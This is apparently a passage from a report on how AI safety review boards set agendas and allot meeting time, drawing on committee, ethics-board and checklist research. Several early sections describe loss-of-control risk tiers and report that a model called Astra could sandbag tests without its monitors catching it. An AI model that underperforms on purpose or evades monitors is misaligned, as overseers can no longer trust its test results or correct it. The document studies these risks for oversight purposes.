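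The four risks match the list in the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories therefore have to assess manipulation even if they lack a good test for it, and they also have to look for other risks of similar gravity. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines catastrophic risk more narrowly. Its definition covers expert-level help with weapons, models that evade the control of their developers or users, and cyberattacks or serious crimes such as murder and theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. It does not include manipulation, so it would not require a company to assess that risk.

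A risk can be on the legal list without having a measurable limit. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyber offense, weapons and loss of control, and has three tiers of danger for each, but it has no tiers for manipulation. A member of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) who wanted to object to a release because of manipulation would have no tier to cite.

OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. At the second tier, a model works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection by a variety of tests. At the third, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that the model is escaping human control. This makes tiers hard to assign, because ordinary tests reveal less about a model the closer it comes to meriting the top tier.

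Testers can partly measure sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling a model to hide an ability they know it has and checking whether their monitors notice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when pushed to evade the monitors, could underperform in tests without being caught. This kind of test doesn't show whether a model would hide an ability unasked. OpenAI's other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. A board should see both findings, because Astra's ability to underperform undetected affects how far members can rely on the other tests.

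An earlier version of Anthropic's policy included reports similar to OpenAI's two, but Anthropic has since replaced them with Risk Reports. OpenAI includes deception on a research list and in arguments about safeguards, while Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has a long chapter on misalignment. Readers of that report are unlikely to miss the subject, but a board may still discuss it only briefly.

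### Should a danger have to be measurable?

The best reason for the criterion is that a threshold nobody can measure cannot bind anyone. Suppose a company promised never to release a model that was "too inclined to deceive". In the week before a launch, a product manager could argue that any model did not fit that description, and the safety staff could not prove otherwise. A threshold score set months earlier is harder to dispute. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) opens with a similar point: "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it."

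A shorter list also saves members time. If every Capabilities Report included a dozen dangers about which staff had found nothing definite, members might get used to skipping those pages and miss a danger that mattered.

The main objection is that a board ends up answering only the questions that tests can answer. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes something similar during testing at OpenAI that year. The company had given some employees access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. It built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do.

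The episode also gives some support to the criterion's defenders, because OpenAI turned the failures into tests before it restored access to the model. But long-range autonomy had been on the research list for over a year, so the company knew the subject mattered well before it had tests that could catch these failures. During that time, a reviewer who waited for a score would have had no reason to raise the subject.

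The two sides are partly answering different questions. It is sensible to require that a danger be measurable before giving it a binding threshold, but not before a board discusses it, because members can talk usefully about something they can't score. They can ask how the model would behave if the tests were wrong, or restrict access until staff know more. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of deception, which shows that a concern without a capability threshold can still strongly influence a release decision. But under the framework, it is a matter of chance whether someone raises such a concern in time. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it needed a broader approach than the current framework provides.

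### What an agenda writer can do

OpenAI's framework doesn't specify who writes the SAG's agenda. Whoever does could improve coverage without waiting for a new policy.

The simplest change would be a standing agenda item for unmeasured risks. At every release review, the chair would go through the research categories and ask what anyone had learned about each since the last review. At two minutes each, OpenAI's five categories would take ten minutes. The item could become a ritual in which everyone reports nothing. To make that less likely, the chair could ask staff for a written paragraph on each category beforehand, including what finding would change their recommendation. Staff could draw on the latest periodic review.

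A company could also have someone outside the product team write some of the questions. People who design tests naturally think of questions that their tests can answer, and people who work on a product may want it to launch. OpenAI already has outside specialists probe its models and record their judgements in surveys, and it values this work for insights that static tests may miss. The organisations that began embedded assessments at the company in November 2026 could do something similar for alignment and monitoring, and their arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest and disputes. But the SAG doesn't have to consult outsiders. They would have more influence if they could put, say, three questions to every release review and receive written answers. Some questions would waste time, because outsiders don't know what staff have already ruled out.

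Finally, staff could attach a page to each Capabilities Report listing what they left out and why. For Astra, the page might have listed the tests they had retired, the thresholds that were preliminary and the research categories they had not examined. OpenAI published some of this in the system card, including its reasons for dropping the two biology tests. Such a list would take little work, and an auditor could later compare it with the minutes to see whether the board had asked about any of the gaps.

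However, people can only list the omissions they know about, and a standing item based on the research categories has the same limit. Of these changes, the outside questions would probably be the most valuable, because the person asking might think of a danger that isn't on any of the company's lists.

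## Dividing the meeting between issues

A board can have every important issue on its agenda and still spend most of the meeting on the wrong ones. To divide the time well, it has to compare how much the decision on each issue could improve with further discussion.

### The value of the last minute

Let *w* be the loss at stake in an issue multiplied by the chance that a full discussion would improve the decision. If a bad decision would do 100 units of harm, and a full discussion has an 8% chance of preventing it, *w* is 8. If discussion could not change the decision, *w* is zero, no matter how serious the issue is.

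Discussion pays off faster on some issues than on others. Suppose that *t* minutes on an issue are worth

*w*(1 − e^(−*t*/τ))

where τ (the Greek letter tau) is a number of minutes that measures how slowly the issue yields. After τ minutes the board has gained 63% of what it could gain by talking, and after twice as long it has gained 86%. The formula fits a discussion in which every minute brings the same small chance, about one in τ, that someone makes the point that improves the decision. Later minutes are worth less because someone has probably made it already.

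One more minute on the issue is worth the slope of this curve, (*w*/τ)e^(−*t*/τ). The slope starts at *w*/τ and falls as the discussion goes on. If the last minute on one issue is worth less than another minute on a second issue would be, the board gains by moving a minute across. It can keep gaining this way until the last minute on each issue is worth the same. Calling that common value λ and solving for *t* gives the time an issue should get:

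*t* = τ ln(*w*/(τλ))

The board picks the λ that makes the times add up to the length of the meeting. If an issue's *w*/τ is smaller than λ, even the first minute on it is worth less than the last minute elsewhere, so the board should leave it out.

A hypothetical board has 120 minutes to discuss three issues. The first is how the model should word its refusals (*w* = 1, τ = 10). The second is whether the safeguards against weapons misuse are good enough (*w* = 8, τ = 30). The third is whether some odd test results are signs of hidden misalignment (*w* = 10, τ = 60).

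| Split | Refusal wording | Weapons safeguards | Hidden misalignment | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 6 min | 47 min | 67 min | 13.5 |
| Equal | 40 min | 40 min | 40 min | 11.7 |
| Lopsided | 60 min | 40 min | 20 min | 9.7 |

The lopsided split loses more than a quarter of the value. Under that split, the last minute on misalignment is worth nearly 500 times as much as the last minute on wording, because after an hour there is almost nothing left to say about wording. A check of coverage alone would miss this difference, since the board covers all three issues in every row.

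The best split also depends on the length of the meeting. A board with less than an hour should skip the wording. A board with only 15 minutes should spend nearly all of them on weapons safeguards because that discussion produces benefits sooner, even though misalignment has the higher *w*.

Nobody can measure *w* or τ precisely, but moderate errors do little harm. If the board thought misalignment was worth 5 when it was worth 10, it would give the issue 50 minutes instead of 67, and the total would fall only from 13.5 to 13.2. A tenfold error is more serious, because a board that thought misalignment was worth 1 would give it 11 minutes and the total would fall to 10.2. Errors of that size are most likely for dangers without a test score, since members have little to base an estimate on.

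### When more time is not the remedy

Now suppose the misalignment question yields ten times more slowly (τ = 600), perhaps because the board has only a vague report that the model sometimes behaved strangely. The question's best share falls from 67 minutes to about 18, although the stakes haven't changed. Those 18 minutes yield only 0.3, and the board would lose just 0.06 overall by dropping the question and spending the time on the other two issues.

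The issue still matters. The best division of the two hours now gives a total of 8.6. If staff spent the week before the meeting rerunning the odd tests and came back with a specific question, τ might return to 60 and the total to 13.5. That gain is larger than the difference between the best and the lopsided split in the original example. So when discussion makes little progress on a grave issue, the chair should assign someone to work on it before the meeting. Giving the issue a short slot on the agenda is reasonable only if that work has been tried or is under way.

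### What the model leaves out

The formula treats the issues as separate and ignores their order, but in a release review they often affect one another. If the model under review has been sandbagging, the board may have to rethink weapons safeguards it has just approved. That is a reason to discuss hidden misalignment early.

It also assumes that the first minute spent on an issue is the most valuable. Some issues, like Parkinson's reactor, need ten minutes of explanation before anyone can say anything useful. Cutting such an item from twenty minutes to eight may turn a very useful discussion into a worthless one, so a board could do worse by trimming every item a little than by dropping one entirely.

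Discussion can also make a decision worse. A confident member may argue a colleague out of a sound doubt, and after an hour of agreeable discussion everyone may feel surer than the evidence warrants. The formula doesn't account for this, because its value never falls as discussion time increases. It also doesn't account for who speaks, and it leaves out any issue that nobody has put on the list. The rule is most useful for checking a draft agenda, when a chair can ask whether ten minutes would do more good on another issue.

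### Does money or importance determine the time?

Few researchers have tested Parkinson's law of triviality directly. *A Note on Committee Behaviour Patterns* (Jordan, 1979) tested it using the records of a local authority committee in what is now Zimbabwe, which met 22 times between August 1977 and July 1978. Jordan found no correlation between how trivial an item was and how long the committee spent on it. An item involving $3,000 in local currency and another involving $7.8 million each took about 25 minutes. One of $93,000 took two minutes, and one of $74,000 took 35. He gives only these four examples and no correlation statistic, so the result is evidence against Parkinson's law but not conclusive.

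The length of the agenda made much more difference. The committee spent an average of 26 minutes on each item when it had five or fewer, and about four and a half minutes when it had more than 30. The count includes 23 items that the committee postponed to its next meeting, so some long agendas probably look faster than they were. But Jordan found a weaker version of the same pattern in a second committee, which spent five minutes per item on an agenda of 30 and three minutes on an agenda of 55. He thought that when members knew the agenda was short, they unconsciously talked longer and chairs relaxed their control.

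A release review with three items on its agenda has reason to watch how it divides its time, because removing small items doesn't guarantee that the most serious of the rest will get the most discussion. Jordan, like Parkinson, suspected that members talk most about what they understand, but he did not measure their understanding.

Littlepage and Poole (1993), in *Time Allocation in Decision-Making Groups*, ran a laboratory test that separated importance from difficulty. They put 91 college students into 24 small groups, and each group made an easy and a difficult decision about an important issue and about a trivial one. The groups spent more time on difficult decisions than on easy ones, but they spent more time on important decisions than on trivial ones in only one of the two tasks. Spending longer on difficult decisions is partly what the time-allocation rule recommends, since slower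 issues often deserve more time. But a decision can be difficult because the options are close, which may lead students to talk at length, or because nobody in the room understands the subject, in which case a committee may say almost nothing.

Recordings of real boards give a little more support to the idea that boards spend longer on more important issues. For *An Observational Analysis of the Impact of Board Dynamics and Directors’ Participation*, Pugliese, Nicholson and Bezemer (2014) filmed three meetings at each of two Australian organisations, which they called Green and Red. Each board discussed 24 items. Green spent 42% of its time on eight strategic items, and Red spent 58% on thirteen. The average strategic item therefore took about 45% longer than the average non-strategic item at Green, and 17% longer at Red. This is the reverse of Parkinson's law of triviality, but the difference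 is small given that a change in government funding had put both organisations' survival in doubt.

Disagreement may attract more time than importance does. *Dallas / City Council*, a website that uses video markers to time the council's items between 2024 and 2026, found that items with four or more votes against took about ten times as long as unanimous ones. Unanimous items still took more time in total because there were 37 times as many of them. The times include residents' speeches, at three minutes each, so a zoning case with many speakers can show a long time even if council members discuss it only briefly. If the same pattern holds in safety reviews, a board could spend less time on a danger that worries all its members equally than on a minor issue they dispute.

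Grant panels offer some evidence on the other half of *w*, the chance that discussion changes anything. *A retrospective analysis of the effect of discussion in teleconference and face-to-face scientific peer-review panels* compared reviewers' scores before the meeting and after discussion, for 260 applications discussed in person and 212 discussed by teleconference. On average, scores changed little in either setting. Panels could probably have skipped discussing most applications and reached much the same result, but an average can hide a few whose scores changed a great deal, not necessarily for the better.

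A board can easily neglect a grave issue if importance has only a weak influence on how it divides its time. This is a more realistic worry than a board being drawn to small issues, since none of this work shows a committee spending longer on an item because it mattered less. The evidence is thin for AI review boards in particular, because it comes from student groups and from bodies that deal with budgets, zoning and grants. Hardly any of it includes an independent estimate of how much time each item deserved.

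### Why small choices absorb people

Small decisions sometimes take far too long, and *Decision Quicksand* (Sela and Berger, 2012) offers an explanation. People expect important decisions to be hard, so when a trivial one turns out to be hard, they take the difficulty as a sign that it matters and spend longer on it.

In one experiment, 121 workers on Amazon's online labor market chose a real assignment to do later. Half were bound by their choice, and the others could switch at any time. Some chose between two assignments, one of which was almost plainly better, and others chose among four with conflicting advantages. In another experiment, 264 people chose between two imaginary flights to a meeting. Everyone saw the same options, but some read them in a small, faint font. The table gives the average time they took to choose, in seconds.

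| Choice | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment, free to switch | 20.2 | 47.8 |
| Assignment, binding | 28.8 | 40.5 |
| Flight, unimportant trip | 35.9 | 51.3 |
| Flight, important trip | 45.2 | 45.0 |

Difficulty added more time to the less important choice in both experiments. The flight result is more telling, because a faint font is not a good reason to think harder about flights. The faint font also raised people's ratings of how important the unimportant decision was, from 3.6 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. When Sela and Berger warned people beforehand that the font might be hard to read, the average time spent on the unimportant trip fell back to 37.5 seconds.

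They then tested whether people spend longer on a decision when they believe they have already spent a long time on it. 261 students chose between two university courses with a clock on the screen. For some of them, the second hand ran at four times its normal speed, so more time seemed to have passed. Among students given a hard but unimportant choice, those with the normal clock took 47 seconds and those with the fast clock took 75.

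The same thing could happen to a board that expects to approve the wording of a refusal in two minutes but finds that both drafts have drawbacks. Members might come to think the wording matters more than they had thought. But Sela and Berger studied people choosing alone, who took under 90 seconds on average. A group might do better because one member can point out that the choice is trivial, or it might do worse because each new opinion makes the choice look harder.

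People also spend too long on large decisions. Columbia Business School's *Complicating Choice* describes experiments by Schrift, Kivetz and Netzer in which people made important decisions harder than necessary, especially when the right answer seemed to come too easily. So when a board discusses a grave danger at length, its members may have made up their minds early and kept talking because a quick decision would have felt irresponsible.

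### The order of the agenda

Littlepage and Poole also found that groups spent more time on decisions that came earlier on the agenda. In *What the Science Says about Meeting Agendas May Surprise You…*, meeting researcher Steven Rogelberg recommends starting the most important business after about five minutes of announcements and other warm-up items. *Meeting sequence*, an advice sheet from Orkney Islands Council in Scotland, instead recommends putting the less important issues first, because otherwise the big ones will use up the time and the committee may never reach the rest.

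The two recommendations are based on much the same observation, that early items tend to overrun, but they differ over which items the committee can leave undiscussed. In a release review, the refusal wording is usually the clear choice, since little is lost if the board never gets to it.

The order of items can affect the decisions as well as the time each item gets. Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues (2021), in *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions*, studied 588 funding decisions by a five-person panel at a large professional services firm. The panel's secretary arranged the research proposals by practice area and then by surname, by application number or at random, so a proposal's place had nothing to do with its merit. When the panel funded two proposals in a row, the second got a share of its request about 23% smaller than it otherwise would have. Towards the end of a meeting, the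 reduction was 55%. A shortage of money doesn't explain this well, because the firm struggled to spend its research budget in most years.

Criscuolo and colleagues attribute the larger effect late in the meeting to fatigue, which suggests that a tired panel leans more on what it has just decided. The result doesn't mean that late items always fare badly, because a proposal's place in the meeting had no clear effect by itself in their main analysis. A safety board that has just accepted one set of safeguards might judge the next set partly by comparison, so it would do better to make its most important judgement while members are fresh.

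The hardest item isn't always the best one to start with, although "hardest item first" is a common version of this advice. Suppose the invented board plans a two-hour meeting but loses the second hour because someone has to leave. If it started with misalignment, for which it had planned 67 minutes, it would discuss nothing else, and the hour would be worth 6.3. If it started with weapons safeguards and gave them 47 minutes, the hour would be worth 8.3. If it split the hour about evenly between the two, the hour would be worth 9.0.

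A chair who isn't sure of having the full time could discuss each serious issue in two passes. The board would spend perhaps 25 minutes on weapons safeguards and 25 on misalignment, then return to whichever had more left to resolve. Members would need a little time to recall where they left off, but they may also notice that what they heard about one issue bears on the other.

### Time budgets

A time budget is a number of minutes that the chair assigns to each item beforehand. The US National Institutes of Health uses one for its grant panels. Its *Study Section Chair's Discussion Cheat Sheet* (2025) gives the first reviewer of an application three to four minutes to describe its likely impact and the main reasons for the score. The second reviewer gets two to three minutes to add anything and point out differences. This treats applicants roughly equally, which matters when they compete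 for the same money. A release board has no such reason to treat its issues equally, and the equal split in the invented example did much worse than the best one.

Maria Church, a consultant who has worked with city councils, recommends giving high-value items more time than minor ones. She describes a council whose meetings ran for at least four hours and whose members went on a retreat to agree on time limits. She also suggests that members might agree to limit debate on items below a certain sum of money. A safety board can't sort its items by sums of money, but it could agree to limit debate on any item that wouldn't change whether or how the company releases the model.

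These recommendations come from practitioners, not from trials, and the Australian recordings suggest that strict timekeeping has drawbacks. Green's chair often interrupted to keep the meeting moving. On an average item, 34% of Green's directors said nothing, compared with 15% at Red, where meetings were longer and looser. Green's directors rated their meetings 6.5 out of 10, and Red's rated theirs 8.6. With only two boards, Pugliese and colleagues can't separate the effect of the chair's style from that of the meetings' length or the people in them. But a chair who cuts people off to keep to a time budget could easily prevent the remark that would have made the discussion worthwhile.

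A budget also needs a rule for what happens when the time runs out. In *3 ways to avoid decision quicksand*, Berger advises people to set a time limit in advance for a choice such as a flight, and to take whichever option they are looking at when it ends. That is sensible for flights, but in a safety review it could let a half-examined danger pass. It would be safer for the chair to stop the discussion and have members decide openly what to give up. They can take a stated number of minutes from another named item, or record the issue as unresolved and say what they still need to know.

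Displaying a clock without setting limits might make boards spend longer on small items. The students who thought more time had passed spent longer on an unimportant choice, and board members who see that they have spent fifteen minutes on wording may conclude that it deserves fifteen more. It is unknown whether this happens in groups, but setting a limit beforehand avoids the risk.

### Approving routine items in one block

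Many committees put uncontroversial items into a "consent agenda", which members approve together without discussion. The Dallas council passes about four-fifths of its items this way. Loughborough University's *Agenda Planning and Timescales* describes a similar system, in which the chair marks such items with a star. A committee member can have the star removed by telling the secretary, usually before the meeting so that others can prepare.

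Approving routine items as a block is safe enough for a review board only if any single member can take an item out. Otherwise, whoever compiles the block could hide a serious issue among routine ones. Members should be able to remove an item without giving a reason, during the meeting as well as before it, because a doubt may occur to someone only after hearing about another issue. Some items don't belong in the block at all, including any change to a safeguard or to the score at which a test counts as a warning.

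Directors who approve items in a block still have to read them between meetings, as Kris Pederson of the accounting firm EY points out in Corporate Board Member's *Refocusing The Board Agenda*. If members of a safety board don't have time to do that, block approval will save time only because nobody has checked the items.

Presentations may be a better place to save time. When the same magazine asked directors where best to cut back, 41% named management presentations. Machold and Farquhar (2013), in *Board Task Evolution*, observed six British boards over time and likewise recommended that boards spend less time passing on information and more time debating strategy. In a release review, staff could easily spend half an hour going through test results that members already have. The chair could ask for written questions two days before the meeting and have staff answer only those aloud. Members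 who hadn't read the report would be at a disadvantage, so this works only if the company gives it to them early enough.

### Settling wording by email

Rogelberg suggests moving a topic out of the meeting and into a group email or a short separate conversation if it concerns only a few attendees. Refusal wording is a good candidate. In the invented example, if two people settled it fully by email, the board could give its whole two hours to the other issues. The total would rise to 14.4, from 13.5 under the best split or 9.7 under the lopsided one. The practice therefore helps most when a board struggles to limit its discussion of wording.

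An email to the whole board could move the argument out of the meeting and let it run for days. It is better for one person to own the draft, collect comments until a fixed date and then decide. Rogelberg recommends naming an owner for agenda items in general, because people are more likely to follow through on a task when their name is publicly attached to it.

Wording can, however, change what a condition requires. Replacing "will monitor" for signs of deception with "will withdraw the model if it finds" them, for example, commits the company to act on what it finds. The board should settle what a condition requires while everyone is present and leave only the phrasing to email. If the person drafting the condition finds that two phrasings would lead the company to do different things, the question should go back to the board.

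## Making sure every criterion is discussed: recordings of research ethics boards

A chair can budget time only for issues that somebody raises. The best evidence on how often boards miss an issue comes from research ethics boards, or IRBs. They apply a fixed set of criteria from the Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with human subjects, so an observer can check whether a discussion covered each one.

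Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule*, made this comparison for 20 meetings at 10 leading American medical centers between November 2006 and July 2009. They recorded and transcribed the boards' reviews of 104 proposed studies. They also read each application, noted any applicable criterion that the researchers had not adequately addressed, and checked whether the board had raised it. They did not count a board as having missed a criterion if the researchers had already dealt with it.

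| Criterion | Applications with a gap | Gaps the board raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting vulnerable subjects | 55 | 48 | 87% |
| Minimising risk | 82 | 65 | 79% |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 39 | 75% |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 27 | 46% |
| Comparing risks with benefits | 91 | 39 | 43% |
| Selecting subjects fairly | 52 | 21 | 40% |

In total, the boards raised 239 of 391 gaps (61%) and missed about one and a half per application. Informed consent came up in 102 of the 104 reviews (98%), but the two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the one for consent includes every review, whether or not the application had a gap.

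The boards did worst on some of the most important questions. Only 13 of the 104 applications adequately compared the study's risks with its benefits, and boards raised the matter in 39 of the other 91. Half of the studies therefore went through review without an adequate comparison in the application or any mention of one in the meeting. In an interview for Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz explained that boards usually left out the benefit because they took it for granted that the research was a good thing. But a board can't tell whether a study's risks are worth taking if it hasn't asked what the study is likely to teach.

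Boards didn't always settle the issues they raised. Of the 65 reviews in which they discussed a gap in minimising risk, two ended without a decision on it.

Difficulty seems to explain only part of what boards skipped. Risk and benefit are hard to think about, and so is the fair selection of subjects, because the board has to consider people who aren't in the study. Lidz found studies that excluded all vulnerable subjects without giving a reason, and boards that didn't ask for one. Excluding children looks like a way of protecting them, even though it may leave doctors not knowing whether a drug works in children. Difficulty explains the gaps in data monitoring less well. A plan for watching safety data during a trial is fairly concrete and easy to ask about, but boards missed more than half of the gaps there.

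### How much a silence proves

When Paul Appelbaum presented the project's results at a conference of research ethics professionals, people in the audience objected that boards do much of their work before they meet. Relias Media's *Study* reports that he conceded the point. A reviewer could have thought hard about a study's benefits before the meeting and seen no need to mention them. This weakens the result only slightly, because the gap was still in the application when it reached the board, and members who hadn't already thought about the benefits had nothing to base their decision on.

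The figures Appelbaum presented look worse than the published ones. For example, boards failed to discuss fair selection 80% of the time and safety monitoring 73% of the time. He appears to have counted every review, including those where the application left the board nothing to ask, so the published figures are a fairer measure of neglect.

The sample is small, and the meetings took place more than 17 years ago. But the institutions were well funded, and Lidz described the discussions as consistently thoughtful and serious. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain the gaps, and a safety board of able and conscientious people shouldn't assume it would do better.

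### Coverage is not time

An earlier poster from the same project seems to suggest the opposite. *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009) reported early findings that boards appeared to give most of their attention to minimising risk and to the quality of the research. They spent less time than the team had expected on revising the language of consent forms.

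Both findings can be true. Suppose a board holds ten 20-minute reviews. If it spends one minute of every review on consent, the subject comes up in 100% of reviews and takes 5% of the time. If it spends ten minutes on minimising risk in eight of the reviews, that subject comes up in 80% of reviews but takes 40% of the time. The 2012 figures count reviews in which a subject came up at all, so they can't show that consent took too long.

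People familiar with the boards disagree about how they spend their time. Appelbaum told the conference that there was "perhaps excessive focus on consent issues" and that members spoke about these the most, which may only mean that consent came up in the most reviews. *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule?* (2013) quotes an IRB member who, on hearing the results, said that members spend "all of our time fussing about the wording". The poster was based on a study of transcripts, so it probably deserves more weight than one member's complaint, but it described its findings as early and gave no times in minutes.

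The topics also overlap. In UMass Medical School's *Topic Codes for IRB Meetings*, the manual the team wrote for classifying remarks, one reviewer objects to researchers' claim that their procedure added no risk, because patients would spend another 20 minutes under anesthetic and receive extra shocks. The manual files this under risk, but the reviewer demanded that the researchers admit the added risk. A board that handles a danger this way tells patients about it without making the procedure any safer.

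The manual has separate codes for what a consent form discloses and for its grammar. One member wanted a form to explain an additional risk, and another pointed out that a sentence on page 39 was incomplete. These remarks differ greatly in value, but both would count equally in a tally of reviews that mention consent.

The same caution applies to a statistic that critics of IRBs often repeat. In *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, Bloss, Nebeker and colleagues (2016) wrote that boards requested changes to the consent document in 88% of cases. But Lidz and Appelbaum found that boards either raised questions about informed consent or requested changes in 92 of the 104 reviews, so some of the 92 may have involved only questions.

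### Why consent forms attract comments

Parkinson thought that committee members talk about what they understand, and the 2009 interviews contain an example. A lawyer on one board, who had no training in medicine or statistics, couldn't make much sense of the medical side of a study, so they concentrated on whether the consent form explained the study and its risks fairly. Another reviewer asked whether their own mother would understand the form. Any board member can check a form this way, including the large majority who can't judge the dose of a new drug.

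Some questions also draw more discussion because nobody can easily be proved wrong about them. Robert Klitzman, a Columbia University psychiatrist who studies IRBs, argues that they focus too much on some subjective issues and too little on others. In *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule?* he gives the example of paying participants, where a board must decide how much money would unduly influence them. If $100 is acceptable, is $150? Members need no expertise to have a view on that, and the regulations don't give an answer.

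Lawyers and funders add to boards' work by making consent forms longer, which gives boards more text to correct. Boards generally want shorter and simpler forms, but universities and the companies that pay for research often want the form to serve as a legal document too. *Assessment of Length and Readability of Informed Consent Documents*, which examined the forms for large trials of COVID-19 vaccines, suggests that forms grow because boards ask for additions, researchers copy sections from older forms, and legal teams try to limit liability.

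Consent is also where a board can most easily show that it has done something. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two clinical studies that went to 35 IRBs between them. Fifteen boards asked for changes to the consent documents and only four asked for changes to the study itself. Of the 65 consent changes requested, 23 concerned readability, syntax, usage or grammar. These counts don't measure what the boards thought about most, because a board may discuss a danger for half an hour, decide that the researchers have dealt with it, and request nothing. Later boards also reviewed studies that another board had already examined, so they may have found little else to fix.

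Members' requests are a poor guide to what they think matters. In *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members*, committee members who were asked to name the most important questions in a review referred to risk and safety 19 times, the design and justification of the research 11 times, and participant information and consent nine times.

Not all boards concentrate on consent. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* found that a committee at a Thai faculty of tropical medicine commented on the methods of more than 90% of clinical studies. According to *Ethical considerations in malaria research proposal review*, the committee's members filled in a form with 19 tick boxes and nine open questions before each meeting. The form may have helped direct members to the methods, but nobody compared the committee with one that had no form.

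### In defence of talking about consent

The law requires research ethics boards to consider consent. UNC's *Articulating Satisfaction of the IRB Review Criteria* (2022) lists eight criteria for approval, two of which require researchers to seek consent and to document it. Boards therefore have good reason to raise consent in every review. They have the same reason to discuss whether risks are minimised and how they weigh against benefits, because those are legal criteria too.

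A better defence is that a board can fix a consent form. If the form omits a side effect, someone can add a sentence that afternoon. Lidz admitted that whether a study will learn anything useful is "a really hard question for an IRB to tackle successfully". In the time-allocation model, a short discussion of a fixable problem can be worth more than a long discussion of a more serious problem on which the board makes no progress.

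Consent also has a special role in research. Rosenfeld (2020) argues in *Institutional Review Board Assessment* that a board must first judge whether a study's risks and benefits are balanced well enough to offer people the choice of taking part. The subjects then decide for themselves, which they can't do sensibly if the consent form is misleading.

This argument depends on people reading and understanding the forms, which Lidz doubts. "I'm not sure an 18-page consent form protects anybody," he said. The COVID-19 vaccine forms were long and difficult. Despite all the work that had gone into them, most didn't tell volunteers in the placebo group what would happen if the vaccine worked, which a volunteer would want to know.

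The defence is even weaker for an AI release. The system card is the nearest thing to a consent form, but most people whom a dangerous model could harm will never read it, and nobody asks their permission. So a safety board can't leave the final judgement about risk to them, and it has less reason than an IRB to spend its time on the card's text.

### A checklist for the chair

Lidz proposes that the chair keep a checklist of the criteria at hand and make sure the board has addressed and decided each one before moving on. Requiring a decision would catch cases like the two in which a board raised a gap on minimising risk but left it unresolved.

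He would also let staff handle some criteria, to leave the board more time for safety and risk. Staff could check an application's privacy protections against a carefully designed list. They could also take over consent if the board had a policy for this and the chair reviewed the results. Brigham Young University already does something similar on a small scale. Under its *IRB Member Review Responsibilities and Guidance*, reviewers note minor problems with consent documents in writing and staff pass them on to the researchers without discussion at the meeting, while major problems still go to the board.

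Both ideas are sensible, but there is little direct evidence for either. No trial appears to have tested whether a chair's checklist makes an IRB raise more of its criteria. Regulators haven't agreed on how to measure whether IRBs protect people. HHS's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024) records a federal webinar at which experts were still discussing four possible approaches.

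The closest test of delegation took place in England. In *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?*, Dixon-Woods, Foy and colleagues (2016) compared six research ethics committees that each had the help of an "ethics officer" with 18 that did not. The officer read each application before the meeting, looked for problems and discussed them with the applicants. This was meant to help committees approve more studies at the first attempt.

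The officers found many problems, but the committees' approval rates didn't change significantly. The average time to a decision fell from 33.3 to 32.0 days in committees with an officer and rose from 32.6 to 32.9 days in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 31% of cases the officer and the applicant had no contact before the meeting. Even when they agreed on a correction, the rules prevented them from changing the application before the committee saw it.

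This is a warning about delegation, but it doesn't test Lidz's proposal, because the committees still reviewed every application as usual and the officers' work took no subject off the agenda. Dixon-Woods and colleagues measured approvals and speed, and a committee that used the help to examine risk more closely might not have improved on either. The lesson for an AI board is that staff need the power to fix the problems they find. If they notice that a Safeguards Report omits a test, they should be able to get it added before the meeting.

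### The surgical checklist in Ontario

Much better evidence on checklists comes from surgery, though the findings are mixed. In 2009, *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* reported results from a varied group of hospitals that had adopted a 19-item list from the World Health Organization (WHO). Complications fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%, and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks, and almost 6,000 hospitals worldwide eventually used the list or expressed interest in it.

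A larger test followed in the Canadian province of Ontario, where hospitals had to report publicly from July 2010 how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, covering three months before and three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

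| Outcome | WHO list, before | WHO list, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklists may have saved some lives. But they are very unlikely to have nearly halved deaths, as happened in the first study. Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths and recorded complications to begin with, so they had less room to improve. Both studies compared hospitals before and after adoption, and neither assigned checklists at random, so other changes over the same months could have affected either result.

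It is also unclear how well the surgical teams used the lists. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using them in 99% or 100% of operations in early 2013. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, was skeptical of these figures in an editorial on the study, reported in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. A hospital that had to publish its compliance rate had good reason to make sure someone completed the form, whether or not the team had stopped to talk.

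Urbach and colleagues noted that other studies had matched the WHO results only when hospitals also trained their teams or adopted a broader safety system with several checklists. Nominal training isn't enough, though, because 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had introduced their checklist with an educational programme or some other special effort.

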